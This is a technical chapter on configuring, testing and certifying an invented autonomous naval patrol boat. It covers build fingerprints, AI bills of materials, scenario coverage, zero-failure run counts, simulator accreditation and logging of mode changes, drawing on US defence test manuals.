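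The navy wants each boat to keep clear of other craft in at least 95 per cent of test encounters. Boat A does so in 198 of 200 runs, or 99 per cent, and Boat B in 42 of 50, or 84 per cent. The testers believe the boats are identical, so they combine the results and report 240 successes in 250 runs, or 96 per cent. The navy therefore accepts both boats, although Boat B falls well short of the 95 per cent requirement.

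The combined figure describes neither boat, and it depends on how many runs each one made. If Boat B had made 200 runs and Boat A 50, at the same rates of success, the total would have been about 87 per cent, and the navy would have rejected a boat that met its target. The mix-up also misleads investigators. An engineer who uses Boat A to repeat one of Boat B's failed encounters will probably see a correct turn, and may close the fault as impossible to reproduce. Separating the results by hull would reveal a difference but not its cause, which could be a camera, a crew or the weather. To find it, the engineer has to know what was aboard each boat on each run.

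### Configuration items, baselines and audits

Configuration management means recording what a product consists of and controlling changes to it. SAE International's *Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts* (2020), a companion to SAE's general industry standard, *Configuration Management Standard* (2019), divides it into five functions: planning the work, identifying the parts to track, controlling changes to them, keeping an account of their current state, and auditing the product against its records. Buyers are meant to adapt these requirements and then put them in contracts. The Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2020), the American military handbook, offers advice that nobody may cite as a requirement. A navy that wants a record of every classifier file should therefore ask for that record in the contract.

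Engineers track a product by its configuration items, such as the invented boat's radar or its control software. They need to divide the boat into enough items to tell a new camera from a new engine, but if they treat every bolt as an item, they will soon fall behind with the records.

As the design develops, engineers approve three descriptions of it, called baselines, and then change them only through a formal procedure. The functional baseline states what the whole system must do and how to verify it. For the invented boat, it might include staying 100 metres clear of other craft. The allocated baseline divides that performance among the items, so the sensors might have to detect small craft at 300 metres, and the engines and rudder might have to complete a turn within a set time. The product baseline describes the finished design. According to *MIL-HDBK-61A*, an older edition of the military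 handbook, this baseline prescribes an item's necessary physical characteristics, the functions that production acceptance tests will check, and the requirements for those tests. Each approved change produces a new baseline, and the earlier ones remain as a history.

Two audits compare the product with these documents. In a functional configuration audit, auditors compare test results with the performance that the functional and allocated baselines require. In a physical configuration audit, they compare a built article with its drawings, parts lists and software documents. On the invented boat, they might check the camera's part number and the list of programs on the computer.

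Auditors usually do the physical audit on an early production article, so it may not reveal what a dockyard fits to the ninth boat two years later. A missed installation cost Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The firm had begun installing new code on its servers in late July. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, later found that a technician had missed one of the eight servers and that no second person had checked. Old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders.

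A system may differ from the one tested in its data rather than its programs. In May 2015 an Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville on a test flight before delivery, killing four of the six people aboard. Press reports, citing people close to the investigation, said that someone installing engine software had accidentally erased calibration data on three of the four engines. The engine computers needed the data to interpret their torque readings. Checking only the software's version number could have missed the problem.

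An auditor inspecting a system has no specification to compare with a network's trained weights. Repeating the training would not verify them, because a second run may produce a different model even if nobody has made a mistake. The auditor can instead check that the file on board is the approved one and that there is a credible record of how the builder made it.

### What a tested baseline contains

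Unlike a product baseline, which describes a design, a tested baseline describes an individual boat on the day of a run. For a conventional boat, it would list the hull, engines, sensors, computers and programs, with serial numbers and versions. An autonomous boat needs several more entries, many for things that can change while the release number stays the same.

| Item | What the file records | What a change could do to the invented boat |
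|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The file itself, its date and its fingerprint | The classifier mistakes more sailing boats for buoys |
| Training data | Dataset version, sources and labelling rules | The next classifier learns from pictures of a different harbour |
| Thresholds | The value of every adjustable setting | The boat starts its turns later |
| Maps and mission data | Chart edition, route and permitted area | The boat steers over a sandbank that an old chart omits |
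| Sensor calibration | Sensor serial number, date, method and measured values | The boat places a dinghy in the wrong position |
| Converted model | Conversion tool, settings and fingerprint of the output | An uncertain object moves from one class to another |
| Operator interface | Software version, screen layout and alarm delays | The operator notices a warning too late |
| Simulator | Versions of the simulator and of its models of sea, sensors and traffic | Calmer simulated water makes dinghies easier to detect |

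Calibration is easy to overlook, since a knock from a mooring line can change it without altering any file. A camera pointing one degree off misplaces an object 300 metres away by about five metres. The boat might then treat a dinghy's camera image and radar echo as two separate objects.

Conversion changes the model deliberately. Developers often train a network with weights stored as 32-bit numbers, then round each weight to one of 256 values so that the network will run on a small onboard processor. Most classifications stay the same, but some can change. For example, if the collision rules treat an object as a fixed buoy once the classifier is at least 70 per cent sure, and the original model is 69 per cent sure that a sailing boat is a buoy while the converted model is 71 per cent sure, only the converted model will cause the system to treat the sailing boat as stationary. Testers who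 test only the original have therefore not tested the model that goes to sea. The file needs the fingerprints of both models and the settings used to convert one into the other.

Some entries, such as the route, will change on every voyage. The navy cannot recertify the hypothetical boat each time an operator draws a new route, so the file should separate mission data from the fixed build. It can then record the exact route used in each run and the range of routes that the certificate permits.

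### Versions and simulators in DoDM 5000.101

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing, DoDM 5000.101, requires test plans to state when, how and how often developers train the models, including any training during the tests. The plans must identify the testing, regression and validation needed as training continues. They must also use data and model versioning to identify changes in the inputs or outputs of AI components, and distinguish real data from synthetic data.

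The manual does not specify how to label a version, so the invented boat's builder might think "3.2" was good enough. A plan written in March also cannot show which classifier was aboard on a night in June, so someone has to make a record at the time of the run. Frequent updates make that record more important. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the rapid pace of configuration changes among the factors that make it hard to generalise from particular tests.

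For simulators, the manual requires testers to work with the programme manager and the contractor to track and document the hardware and software configuration throughout acquisition. The rule covers "live, virtual, constructive" environments, which combine real people using real equipment, real people using simulated equipment, and wholly simulated forces.

Suppose the builder of the invented boat runs 1,000 simulated encounters and installs a new model of the waves after the first 500. The boat detects more dinghies in the second half. If nobody recorded the simulator's version, the testers may give the credit to a classifier that has not changed. (Whether either set of waves resembles the real sea is a separate question.)

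The manual also asks test organisations to work with the programme manager on contract terms that would give them access to the developer's configuration management network. With that access, a tester could look up what changed between Boat A and Boat B instead of relying on the number on the screen.

### Fingerprints that tie a run to a build

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the contents of a file. The common method SHA-256 produces 64 letters and digits, whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one weight gives a completely different one. Two different files could in theory share a fingerprint, but there are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so for practical purposes this does not happen by accident.

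On the invented boat, the procedure could work like this:

1. The builder finishes a release, calculates a fingerprint for each file, and lists them all in a manifest. It then calculates a fingerprint of the manifest, which serves as a single fingerprint for the whole build.
2. When the boat starts up, its computer repeats the calculation on the files it has loaded.
3. The computer writes the build fingerprint into the log before each run.
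4. A tester compares the log with the manifest and assigns the result to the build that was actually aboard.

If Boat A logged a fingerprint beginning 9f3a and Boat B logged one beginning c41d, the testers would discover on the first morning, before combining any results, that the boats were running different builds.

A changed fingerprint doesn't show how much has changed. If the builder recompiles the same code with a new date inside it, the fingerprint may change as completely as it would after retraining, so an engineer has to find out what differs and whether it matters. A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the system works well, because a poor classifier that hasn't changed since testing will match too.

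Fingerprints also cover only files, so they don't change when salt gets on a lens or a bracket comes loose, and a calibration file can still match after the camera has moved. The navy has to archive the files as well, because nobody can rebuild a file from its fingerprint. If the builder overwrites Boat B's weights and the navy has no copy, it can show that a replacement is different but can't run the original.

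The boat also calculates its own fingerprint, so faulty or hostile software could report the expected value while running something else. A tester could guard against this by reading the storage with a separate device, or the builder could fit a security chip that measures the software as it loads. Even then, anyone who can edit the log could replace the fingerprint afterwards.

### Signed records

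Digital signatures make later edits detectable. The signer uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the record has not changed since. But a valid signature does not make the contents true. If the invented boat's test director signs a log that names the wrong camera, the signature will still be valid.

The same problem arises earlier, when a builder describes how it trained a model. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, point out that developers write their own model cards, which are unverified. Their prototype platform acts as a neutral observer by doing the training itself. A developer submits the data, starting model and settings, but cannot run code on the platform. The platform trains the model by a fixed procedure, calculates fingerprints of the inputs and outputs, and signs a record that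 links them.

In their evaluation, the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files and added negligible computing overhead. But it supports only certain classification and regression tasks in one software framework, and developers cannot use their own training scripts. The record also ends when training ends, so it would not show whether someone later installed the right model on a boat.

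The underlying technique, which signs each step separately, could cover the rest of the process. For the invented boat, the steps might be training, conversion, installation and the run. The file leaving each step would need the same fingerprint as the file entering the next. If an independent test range signed the final step, neither the builder nor the crew could substitute another build afterwards without causing a fingerprint mismatch.

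### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. In July 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies updated their baseline for these lists in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), adding fingerprints of executable components and the author's signature. But the component version is still whatever label the producer uses to mark a change, and the list may leave out files that are not code. A list for the invented boat could therefore give the version as 3.2 and omit the weights and charts. CISA acknowledges that AI may need additional elements.

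The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had proposed such elements in May. Its voluntary list includes fingerprints of a model's weights and datasets, as well as the model's training, ancestry and known limitations. It also has entries for firmware and for links to any separate hardware list. A list that included the weights' fingerprint would have distinguished the two boats. The group considered an entry for a system's level of autonomy but decided against it, noting that countries may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. The list has no entry for sensor calibration either. A navy could use the list for part of the tested baseline, but would still have to record what the boat is allowed to do and how its cameras were aligned.

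Another proposal, *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025), covers testing in more detail. Its fields include the test datasets, their sizes and the proportion of each class. For the invented boat's classifier, these fields would show whether a high score came from a test set with a thousand tankers and only three dinghies.

Military training data may be too secret to put in such a list. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends binding the data to the model without exposing the data. The invented boat's builder could record a description and a fingerprint of its classified pictures. An auditor with the right clearance could later check that the stored pictures match that record, but only an observed training run would show that the builder had used them.

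A bill of materials can have every required field and still contain little useful information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined lists generated for about 97,900 models with more than 100 downloads each on a public sharing site. A program filled in each list from whatever the developers had published. Every list had the required fields, but details such as limitations and safety risks were often sparse or missing. A navy can require fuller entries in its contracts with defence builders, but it would still need to read them, because a program that checks only for the required fields would have accepted all of these lists.

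The Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) now makes some of these records compulsory for American military software, from firmware to cloud services. It requires machine-readable evidence of a program's components and of how its developers built it, including a "cryptographically verifiable chain of custody". It exempts software developed with research or prototype funding until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. A boat that began as a prototype could therefore reach that point with a year of trial results and no reliable record of which build produced them.

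### Following the links in both directions

Fingerprints identify builds, but someone still has to connect each build to the requirements that its tests support. India's military airworthiness centre, CEMILAC, uses a table for the first part of this task. In its *Achieving Means of Compliance with Test Requirement Traceability Matrix (TRTM)*, the table has a row for each requirement and a column for each way of verifying it: inspection, analysis, simulation, similarity to a proven system, and laboratory, ground and flight tests.

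The sample rows appear to describe a radar. Engineers would check its sensitivity on a single-unit rig, its data fusion on an integrated-system rig, and its accuracy during manoeuvres on the actual aircraft. An empty row means that nobody has arranged to verify that requirement. CEMILAC prefers some method to cover every requirement before flight trials begin.

The Indian matrix has no column for the build. CEMILAC asks for that information in the test results, which should state the versions of the test specification and the item, and the version and calibration of the tools. The tools matter because a faulty instrument can hide a fault in the product. The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in 1990 with a misshapen main mirror because a lens in the device that guided the polishing was about 1.3 millimetres out of place. On the invented boat, an error in the instrument that measures the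 distance to a dinghy could cause failed tests to be recorded as passes.

An autonomous system needs all this in one table, with a row for each run. These two rows come from the invented boats.

| Requirement | Authorised function | Scenario | Run | Build fingerprint | Log | Result | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-7: stay 100 metres clear of small craft | Avoid collisions in Patrol | Sailing dinghy crosses ahead by day | Boat A, run 14 | 9f3a… | L-0614 | Pass: 112 metres | None |
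| CA-7: stay 100 metres clear of small craft | Avoid collisions in Patrol | Sailing dinghy crosses ahead by day | Boat B, run 15 | c41d… | L-0615 | Fail: 71 metres | Build not the one in the test plan |

An official can search this table for CA-7 to find every run that tested the requirement, and an engineer can search it for c41d to find every result from the second build. The engineer's search is impossible if the table records only "version 3.2". Neither search can establish that a crossing dinghy is a good test of the requirement, so somebody must argue that separately.

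### How much detail each view needs

Someone who holds the configuration view needs the most complete inventory, because nobody will compare an item that is missing from the list. Listing files takes little effort, since an ordinary computer can calculate the fingerprint of a large classifier file in seconds. Most of the effort goes into physically checking every hull and investigating differences that turn out to be harmless.

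A defender of assurance cases can be more selective about what to record. A claim about how far away the radar detects a dinghy depends on the radar, its settings and its mounting, but probably not on the colours of the operator's screen. The case does need more detail about the training data, because much of the argument for the classifier depends on it. Experienced engineers, whose time is expensive, have to decide which items each claim depends on. If they overlook an item, a later change to it will not prompt anyone to review the claim.

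If each task is certified separately, the record for a simple task needs less detail, but every renewal needs a new record. Following a drawn route may not depend on the classifier, while collision avoidance depends on nearly the whole system. With six boats and monthly releases, the navy would need 72 records of installed builds a year. That is practical only if the boats and the builder's tools produce most of each record automatically.

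Files and physical parts call for different choices under any of these views. It makes sense to archive every file from every run, because the navy can ignore a fingerprint it turns out not to need but can't go back and record weights after someone has overwritten them. Measuring the alignment of every camera before every run could take up much of a short trial, so the navy has to decide which measurements to repeat and how often. A sensible rule would be to check alignment before and after each day's runs, and to treat the day's results as doubtful if the two measurements disagree.

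## Choosing test scenarios and deciding how many runs are enough

Suppose the hypothetical Boat A made all 200 of its runs against one sailing dinghy on calm mornings. The fingerprints would show which build was aboard each time, but the navy would not know how that build handles ferries or choppy water. The testers have to choose which vessels and conditions the boat will face, then decide how many runs are enough.

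Testers cannot try every combination of weather, obstacles, other traffic, friendly forces and enemy action. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems estimates that the combinations could easily run to billions or trillions. In the guidebook, "coverage" means the range of conditions in which testers understand how the system performs, which is different from code coverage. NIST, the American standards institute, considers code coverage and similar structural measures badly inadequate for many problems of autonomy, and is developing ways to measure how much of the input space the tests have covered.

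### From the operating envelope to scenarios

The first factors come from the operating envelope. For the invented boat, they include light, visibility, sea state and distance from the shipping lanes. A checklist helps testers find others. PEGASUS, a German research project on automated driving, describes a road scenario in six layers, according to Applied Intuition, a company that sells simulation software. For a harbour, the layers might be the coastline and seabed; buoys and marked lanes; temporary changes such as dredging; other vessels and swimmers; weather and light; and digital information such as charts.

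The testers then choose a few values for each factor, including values at the edge of the envelope. If the certificate will allow patrols in two kilometres of visibility, runs at two kilometres are more informative than runs at ten. Some edges are harder to find because they depend on how the system works internally. To find these, the guidebook recommends software that searches a simulation for conditions where a small change in input produces a large change in behaviour. Testers can then try those conditions at sea.

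Besides ordinary conditions, testers include faults, such as a camera picture that freezes or a radio link that drops halfway through a turn, and check that the boat falls back as its authorisation requires. They also include rare events, such as a capsized dinghy or a barge under tow, and hostile action. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), which sets out what a test strategy must contain, requires testers to judge effectiveness in a "contested, congested, and constrained environment". For the invented boat, that could mean false satellite signals or a smuggler who hides behind a ferry.

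Testers can script only the tricks they think of, so the navy could also pay a few experienced sailors to play smugglers and choose their own tactics. It could then write up any tactic that works as a new scenario.

### Covering every pair of conditions

Some failures appear only when several conditions coincide. NIST (2024) gives the example of a car whose automated system did not brake for a lorry's trailer. The trailer was white, high off the ground and positioned across the road, and the sky behind it was bright. Tests that varied one of these conditions at a time could have missed the problem.

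Combinatorial testing chooses scenarios so that every combination of values for a given number of factors appears at least once. The table does this for every pair of factors, using four factors with three values each.

| Scenario | Light | Sea | Other craft | Approaches from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High sun | Calm | Dinghy | Ahead |
| 2 | High sun | Slight | Fishing boat | Port |
| 3 | High sun | Choppy | Ferry | Starboard |
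| 4 | Low sun | Calm | Fishing boat | Starboard |
| 5 | Low sun | Slight | Ferry | Ahead |
| 6 | Low sun | Choppy | Dinghy | Port |
| 7 | Overcast | Calm | Ferry | Port |
| 8 | Overcast | Slight | Dinghy | Starboard |
| 9 | Overcast | Choppy | Fishing boat | Ahead |

Every pair of values from different columns, such as low sun and a ferry, appears together in at least one scenario. Nine runs cover all 54 such pairs, whereas testing every full combination would take 81. The reduction grows with the number of factors. Thirteen factors with three values each have about 1.6 million full combinations, but fifteen scenarios can cover every pair.

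Scenarios that cover every pair of settings can still miss a failure that needs three settings together. Suppose the invented boat's cameras lose a dinghy only when a low sun glares off a calm sea. Scenario 6 has the low sun and the dinghy, but in choppy water, so all nine runs could succeed. The nine scenarios contain only 36 of the 108 possible triples. Covering every triple would take 27 scenarios, a third of the full set. In a smaller example from Ministry of Testing's *Software testers unite*, 11 tests cover every triple of five two-valued settings, out of 32 possible combinations.

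How many conditions to test in combination depends on how many a typical failure involves. TechHQ, a trade publication, reports that NIST studies from 1999 to 2004 found that virtually all software failures involved between one and six factors. Those studies predate modern neural networks, so they are weak evidence about a classifier. In a 2023 comparison on automated driving, which NIST cites, tests that covered every three-way combination of conditions found all the types of fault the researchers had listed. Random tests and tests guided by a search algorithm did not do so in every experiment, though all the methods found some faulty behaviour.

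Testing larger combinations also requires more work beyond the extra runs. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2008) point out in *Automated Combinatorial Test Methods* that testers must work out the expected result for every set of inputs. For example, they must decide in advance what the boat should do when a ferry and a dinghy approach together.

The same arithmetic can measure the coverage of tests already run. In a NIST example, four tests of four two-valued factors contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, a coverage of 79 per cent. NIST (2021) also describes how to measure the difference in coverage between two sets. The navy could compare a month of recorded harbour traffic with its test runs and list the combinations that occur in the harbour but not in the tests. DoDM 5000.101, the Department of Defense manual on operational testing, similarly suggests judging whether test data are adequate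 by how much they differ from the training data and how closely their combinations match those of the operational environment.

A combinatorial coverage score does not account for factors that nobody listed. If the testers never thought of wooden hulls, they could cover every pair of listed values and still use only fibreglass dinghies. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, make the modest claim that the technique can add confidence.

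### What a scenario record must hold

A planning table can describe a scenario as "low sun, choppy, dinghy, port", but two teams could stage very different encounters from that description. The file needs a record detailed enough that a team with no knowledge of the first trial could repeat it. This example expands Scenario 6 and adds a fault.

| Field | Entry for the invented boat |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Requirement CA-7, stay 100 metres clear of small craft; function, avoid collisions in Patrol |
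| Starting positions | Boat at half speed on its drawn route; wooden dinghy, 3.5 metres long, 600 metres away on the port bow and on a collision course at 3 knots |
| Surroundings | Sun 3 to 8 degrees above the horizon, behind the dinghy; waves 0.6 to 0.9 metres high; visibility over 5 kilometres |
| Events | Radio link fails when the dinghy is 400 metres away |
| Behaviour of others | Dinghy holds its course and speed unless the boat comes within 50 metres |
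| Operator | On watch; does not know when the dinghy will appear |
| Measure | Closest distance, from position recorders on both craft; 100 metres or more is a pass |
| End of run | Dinghy is clear, or the safety officer stops the boat |
| Validity | Discard and repeat if the waves, sun or speeds were outside the stated ranges |

The dinghy's instructions are easy to leave out, but if its skipper turns away early out of politeness, the invented boat will pass whatever its software does. Testers also have to write the rule on discarding runs before the trial, because if they write it afterwards they may find reasons to discard the failures. For a simulated scenario, the record needs the simulator's version and the seed, which is the starting number used to generate random waves and traffic. The log of each run then adds the measured conditions and the build fingerprint.

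### How many successes rule out a given failure rate

A hundred test runs without a failure do not rule out that a boat fails in one of every hundred encounters on average. A boat with that failure rate succeeds in any one run with probability 0.99, so if the runs are independent, it succeeds in all hundred with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

In general, a system with failure rate *p* completes *n* independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough runs that a system failing at that rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record:

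(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). For a failure rate of 1 per cent, this is 298.1, so the testers need 299 runs. For 0.1 per cent, they need 2,995. Three divided by the failure rate is a handy approximation.

This zero-failure bound means that a boat with a failure rate of *p* or worse would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of completing every run without a failure. It does not mean that the boat tested has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

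The formula also gives the failure rates that a number of successful runs can rule out. In the dawn trials, the invented boat's thermal camera found the wooden dinghy at about 150 metres or more in all 30 runs. This rules out failure rates above about 9.5 per cent, so the camera could still miss one dinghy in eleven at that distance. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many dinghies are out at dawn and what else would prevent a collision.

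Supporting the 1 per cent claim takes 299 runs if the plan allows no failures and 473 if it allows one, and the testers must choose the plan before they start. If they aim for 299 clean runs, see a failure, and keep going until the total seems to support the claim, they have given the boat extra chances to pass and the stated confidence is wrong. The guidebook encourages sequential testing, in which early results shape later tests, but that requires statistical methods designed for it.

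### How the assumptions fail

The bound assumes that the runs are independent. This may not hold in a real trial, where the same dinghy and crew might make ten approaches in one afternoon in the same light. In the extreme case, all the runs on a given day succeed or fail together, so 300 runs over 30 days carry only as much information as 30 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Repeating an identical simulation 300 times with the same seed may provide no more information than running it once.

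It also assumes that the runs include each kind of situation about as often as the boat will meet it in service. Trials tend to avoid bad weather, and hired skippers behave more predictably than holidaymakers. The nine scenarios in the table are a poor sample too, because a third of them involve ferries, which might make up 2 per cent of the harbour's traffic. That mix suits a search for faults, but to estimate a failure rate, the testers should draw encounters at random from recorded traffic. Even then, the rate will not apply to smugglers, who will look for the situation the boat handles worst and repeat it.

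Finally, the build must stay the same across runs, and development trials often break this condition. In 2022 and 2023, an AI-controlled X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, made 21 test flights in an American research programme. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. This was a good way to develop the software, but it means the flights were not 21 runs of one system. Testers also need a rule for counting runs that a person stopped, because leaving them out may remove runs that were about to fail.

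### Three flights of the Gripen E

Published trials of autonomous military systems rarely come near these numbers. Saab, a Swedish aircraft maker, and Helsing announced the results of three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025 in which Helsing's Centaur software controlled a Gripen E fighter with a safety pilot aboard. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated combat beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, it faced a real Gripen D, which it tracked with the Gripen E's own sensors, and the testers varied the starting distances and speeds.

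The design was sensible because it put new software in a real aircraft with a pilot ready to take over, then introduced a live opponent. The flights are evidence that the software can work in the air, but they could not establish a failure rate. If each flight counts as one independent success, three successes rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent. Each flight could include several engagements, and counting them separately would lower that figure, but engagements on the same day with the same aircraft are far from independent.

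### Four kinds of dataset

It is easier to run many tests on a component than on the whole system. A computer can run the hypothetical boat's classifier on 3,000 pictures in minutes, but the result means little if the builder has already tuned the classifier to those pictures. DoDM 5000.101 therefore distinguishes four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model; never used to judge operational performance | Developers and testers |
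| Validation | Checks learning and helps developers adjust the training settings | Developers and testers |
| Test | Measures the finished model's abilities and limits | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Measures performance on new examples in realistic conditions | Testers only |

The independent set must not contain any item from the other three sets. It should include both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of examples and allow for erroneous inputs. According to the manual, it is expected to grow over time.

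A builder can overfit to a test set without cheating. Suppose the requirement is to recognise 95 out of 100 sailing boats, and the builder trains twenty versions of the classifier, each of which would recognise 90 per cent in the long run. Each version has about a 6 per cent chance of scoring at least 95 on a particular set of 100 pictures by luck. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one of the twenty will do so is about 70 per cent. The builder would naturally pick that version and report that it meets the requirement, but it would probably recognise only about 90 per cent of sailing boats in new pictures.

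The manual is inconsistent about who may see the test data. It describes the test set as shared by developers and testers, but under its data management rules, test organisations are to withhold "the test datasets" for independent testing. That phrase presumably refers to the independent set, and a contract should state this.

Ensuring that no picture appears in both the training and test data also gives only weak independence. A classifier trained on one frame of a trawler will easily classify another taken a second later, so the navy should keep whole vessels and whole days out of the builder's data. If the testers tell the builder which withheld pictures each version got wrong, those pictures gradually become training data, and the testers need new ones.

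### Live, virtual and constructive testing

Pictures test only the classifier. To test the whole boat thousands of times, the navy needs simulation, which it can combine with real elements. In a constructive test of the invented boat, the boat, the traffic and the operator would all be simulated. In a virtual test, a real operator would control a simulated boat. In a live test, the real boat would meet a real dinghy. The navy could also practise near misses safely by sailing the real boat in an empty bay while sending its computer radar echoes of a simulated ferry.

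Like QinetiQ's researchers, the Department of Defense guidebook recommends starting mainly in simulation and adding real elements as the system matures. It describes a cycle in which testers run a very large batch of fast simulations to find where performance starts to break down. They then use their few expensive live runs there, because they learn little from a test that the system is certain to pass or certain to fail. If the live results disagree with the simulation, the usual cause is a flaw in the simulation's models or assumptions. The testers fix the flaw and repeat the affected batch.

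An American operational test can use simulated runs in place of live data only after the simulator itself is approved. Verification checks that the simulator works as its designers intended, validation checks that it represents the real world well enough for its purpose, and accreditation is an official's decision to accept it for that purpose. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets out the process, which would apply to the invented boat's simulator roughly as follows.

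1. The operational test agency writes an accreditation plan at the start. It states what the simulator is for and how much error is acceptable, such as five metres in the closest distance to another craft.
2. The manager of the simulator plans which conditions to compare, and uses statistics to work out how many live and simulated runs the comparison needs.
3. The team predicts the result of each sea trial, carries out the trial, and compares the two under matching conditions. It may not validate the simulator with data that engineers used to build or adjust it.
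4. The team estimates the remaining uncertainty and reports the assumptions and limitations.
5. The agency accredits the simulator for the conditions in which the comparison supports it. Only then do the runs for record begin, though for programmes on its oversight list the Pentagon's operational test office can grant a waiver.

The manual distinguishes random error, which shrinks as runs accumulate, from systematic error, which does not. Suppose the simulated rudder responds too quickly, so the simulator overstates every closest distance by ten metres. An encounter that the real boat would fail by coming within 95 metres would be recorded as a success at 105 metres. Even with 2,995 simulated runs without a failure, the navy could make a sound statistical claim only about the simulated boat, not the real one.

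The other danger is extrapolating beyond the conditions tested live. If the sea trials covered waves up to one metre, comparing the simulation with them gives little support to simulated runs in two-metre waves. The manual allows some extrapolation where physical laws or other well-established knowledge justify it, and otherwise suggests alternatives such as expert review or comparison with a more detailed model. Physics might justify extrapolating a model of the hull to higher waves, but not a prediction of how the classifier will perform in spray. According to the manual, a lack of live data may sometimes prevent accreditation for the untested conditions.

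### Coverage, varied evidence or competence

People who hold the configuration view put coverage first, and want each requirement tested across the envelope on the build that will enter service. But at ten sea runs a day, 299 runs take a month, so testing never ends if the builder releases a new version every month and each version needs all 299 runs again. How much evidence can carry over from an old build to a new one is a separate dispute.

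Defenders of assurance cases would combine several sources of evidence. The guidebook likewise states that no single method can produce enough evidence, and it recommends Bayesian statistics, which update an earlier estimate as new results arrive. If reviewers agreed that the simulations and component tests were worth 200 successful sea runs, 99 more successful runs would reach the 1 per cent bound. The figure of 200 is a judgement, though, and a builder under time pressure will argue for a higher one. The guidebook also accepts weaker evidence about a system if a validated monitor can override it, but the testers would then need good evidence that the monitor works.

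Under the task-based view, 299 successes spread over four tasks are not enough, because perhaps only thirty of them involved following a vessel. Each task needs its own total, so four tasks at the 1 per cent level need 1,196 runs unless some runs test several tasks at once. The navy can reduce that number by setting less strict requirements for tasks where failure does little harm, such as losing sight of a trawler, than for those where it could kill someone, such as hitting a kayak.

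A navy could find out which approach best predicts performance. Before each of twenty releases entered service, it would record the share of condition pairs tested, the reviewers' stated confidence in the assurance case, and the success rate for each task. Collisions would be too rare to compare, so the boats would log how often they passed within 100 metres of another craft per thousand encounters, along with the traffic and weather. The best predictor would be the score that most reliably separated the releases that performed well from those that performed badly. Releases with poor scores would normally stay in harbour, so the navy would have to send some of them out too, with a safety crew aboard, to see whether they perform as badly as predicted.

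## Recording changes of mode and human interventions

When a navy sends out a release that scored badly in testing, the safety crew aboard will sometimes take the helm. Suppose the invented patrol boat steers towards a moored yacht and a crew member turns it away. The position recorders show that the boat passed the yacht at 120 metres, which meets the 100-metre requirement. Unless somebody logged the takeover, an analyst will attribute the turn to the collision rules instead of the crew member.

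The same logs show whether the boat stayed within its authority, for instance by giving up its pursuit of a trawler once it had to avoid a ferry, and whether the operator was ready when the boat requested help. They can also help establish who was responsible. In Britain, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), legal responsibility for driving a self-driving car depends on whether the self-driving system is engaged. An investigator therefore has to know exactly when control passed between the system and a person, and a naval inquiry into a collision would need the same information.

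### The mode diagram

A mode diagram shows every mode a system can be in and every permitted change between them, usually as boxes joined by arrows. The invented boat has three modes (Patrol, Follow and Remote) and a fallback state, Stopped. The operator, the boat's control software or a separate safety monitor may start a change. This table contains the same information as the diagram, and each cell lists which of the three may start that change.

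| From | To Patrol | To Follow | To Remote | To Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | – | Operator | Operator | Operator, software or monitor |
| Follow | Operator or software | – | Operator | Operator or monitor |
| Remote | Operator | Nobody | – | Operator or software |
| Stopped | Operator | Nobody | Operator | – |

Twelve possible changes of mode and three initiators make 36 cases, of which the table permits 15 and forbids 21. For example, the software may not start Follow, because only the operator may choose a vessel. It may prompt the operator to take the helm, but it may not switch to Remote by itself, because the operator might have left the room.

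Testers should create the condition that triggers each permitted transition and check that the boat changes mode promptly and stays safe while doing so. They should also try to force every forbidden transition, for example by sending a Follow command to a stopped boat or resending an old selection after the boat has returned to Patrol, and check that nothing happens.

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems does not state this rule, but it recommends failure path testing, in which testers deliberately provoke errors. Its examples include invalid inputs, failed networks and race conditions, where the result depends on which of two events happens first. On the invented boat, the operator might take the helm in the same tenth of a second that the monitor stops the engines. The designers could give either command priority, but the screen must not show Remote while the engines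 don't respond to the operator.

A trial in which the boat rejects a forbidden command shows only that it did so once. But mode logic is conventional code with few states, so engineers can often use a program to check every possible sequence of events, which they cannot do for the classifier. They still need trials to confirm that the system installed on the boat behaves like the code they checked.

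### What a log entry contains

This entry records the invented boat losing its radio link while following a trawler.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:10.4, accurate to 0.1 seconds |
| Build fingerprint | 9f3a… |
| Mode before and after | Follow, then Patrol |
| Started by | Control software |
| Reason | No signal from shore for 5 seconds; authority to follow ends when the link fails |
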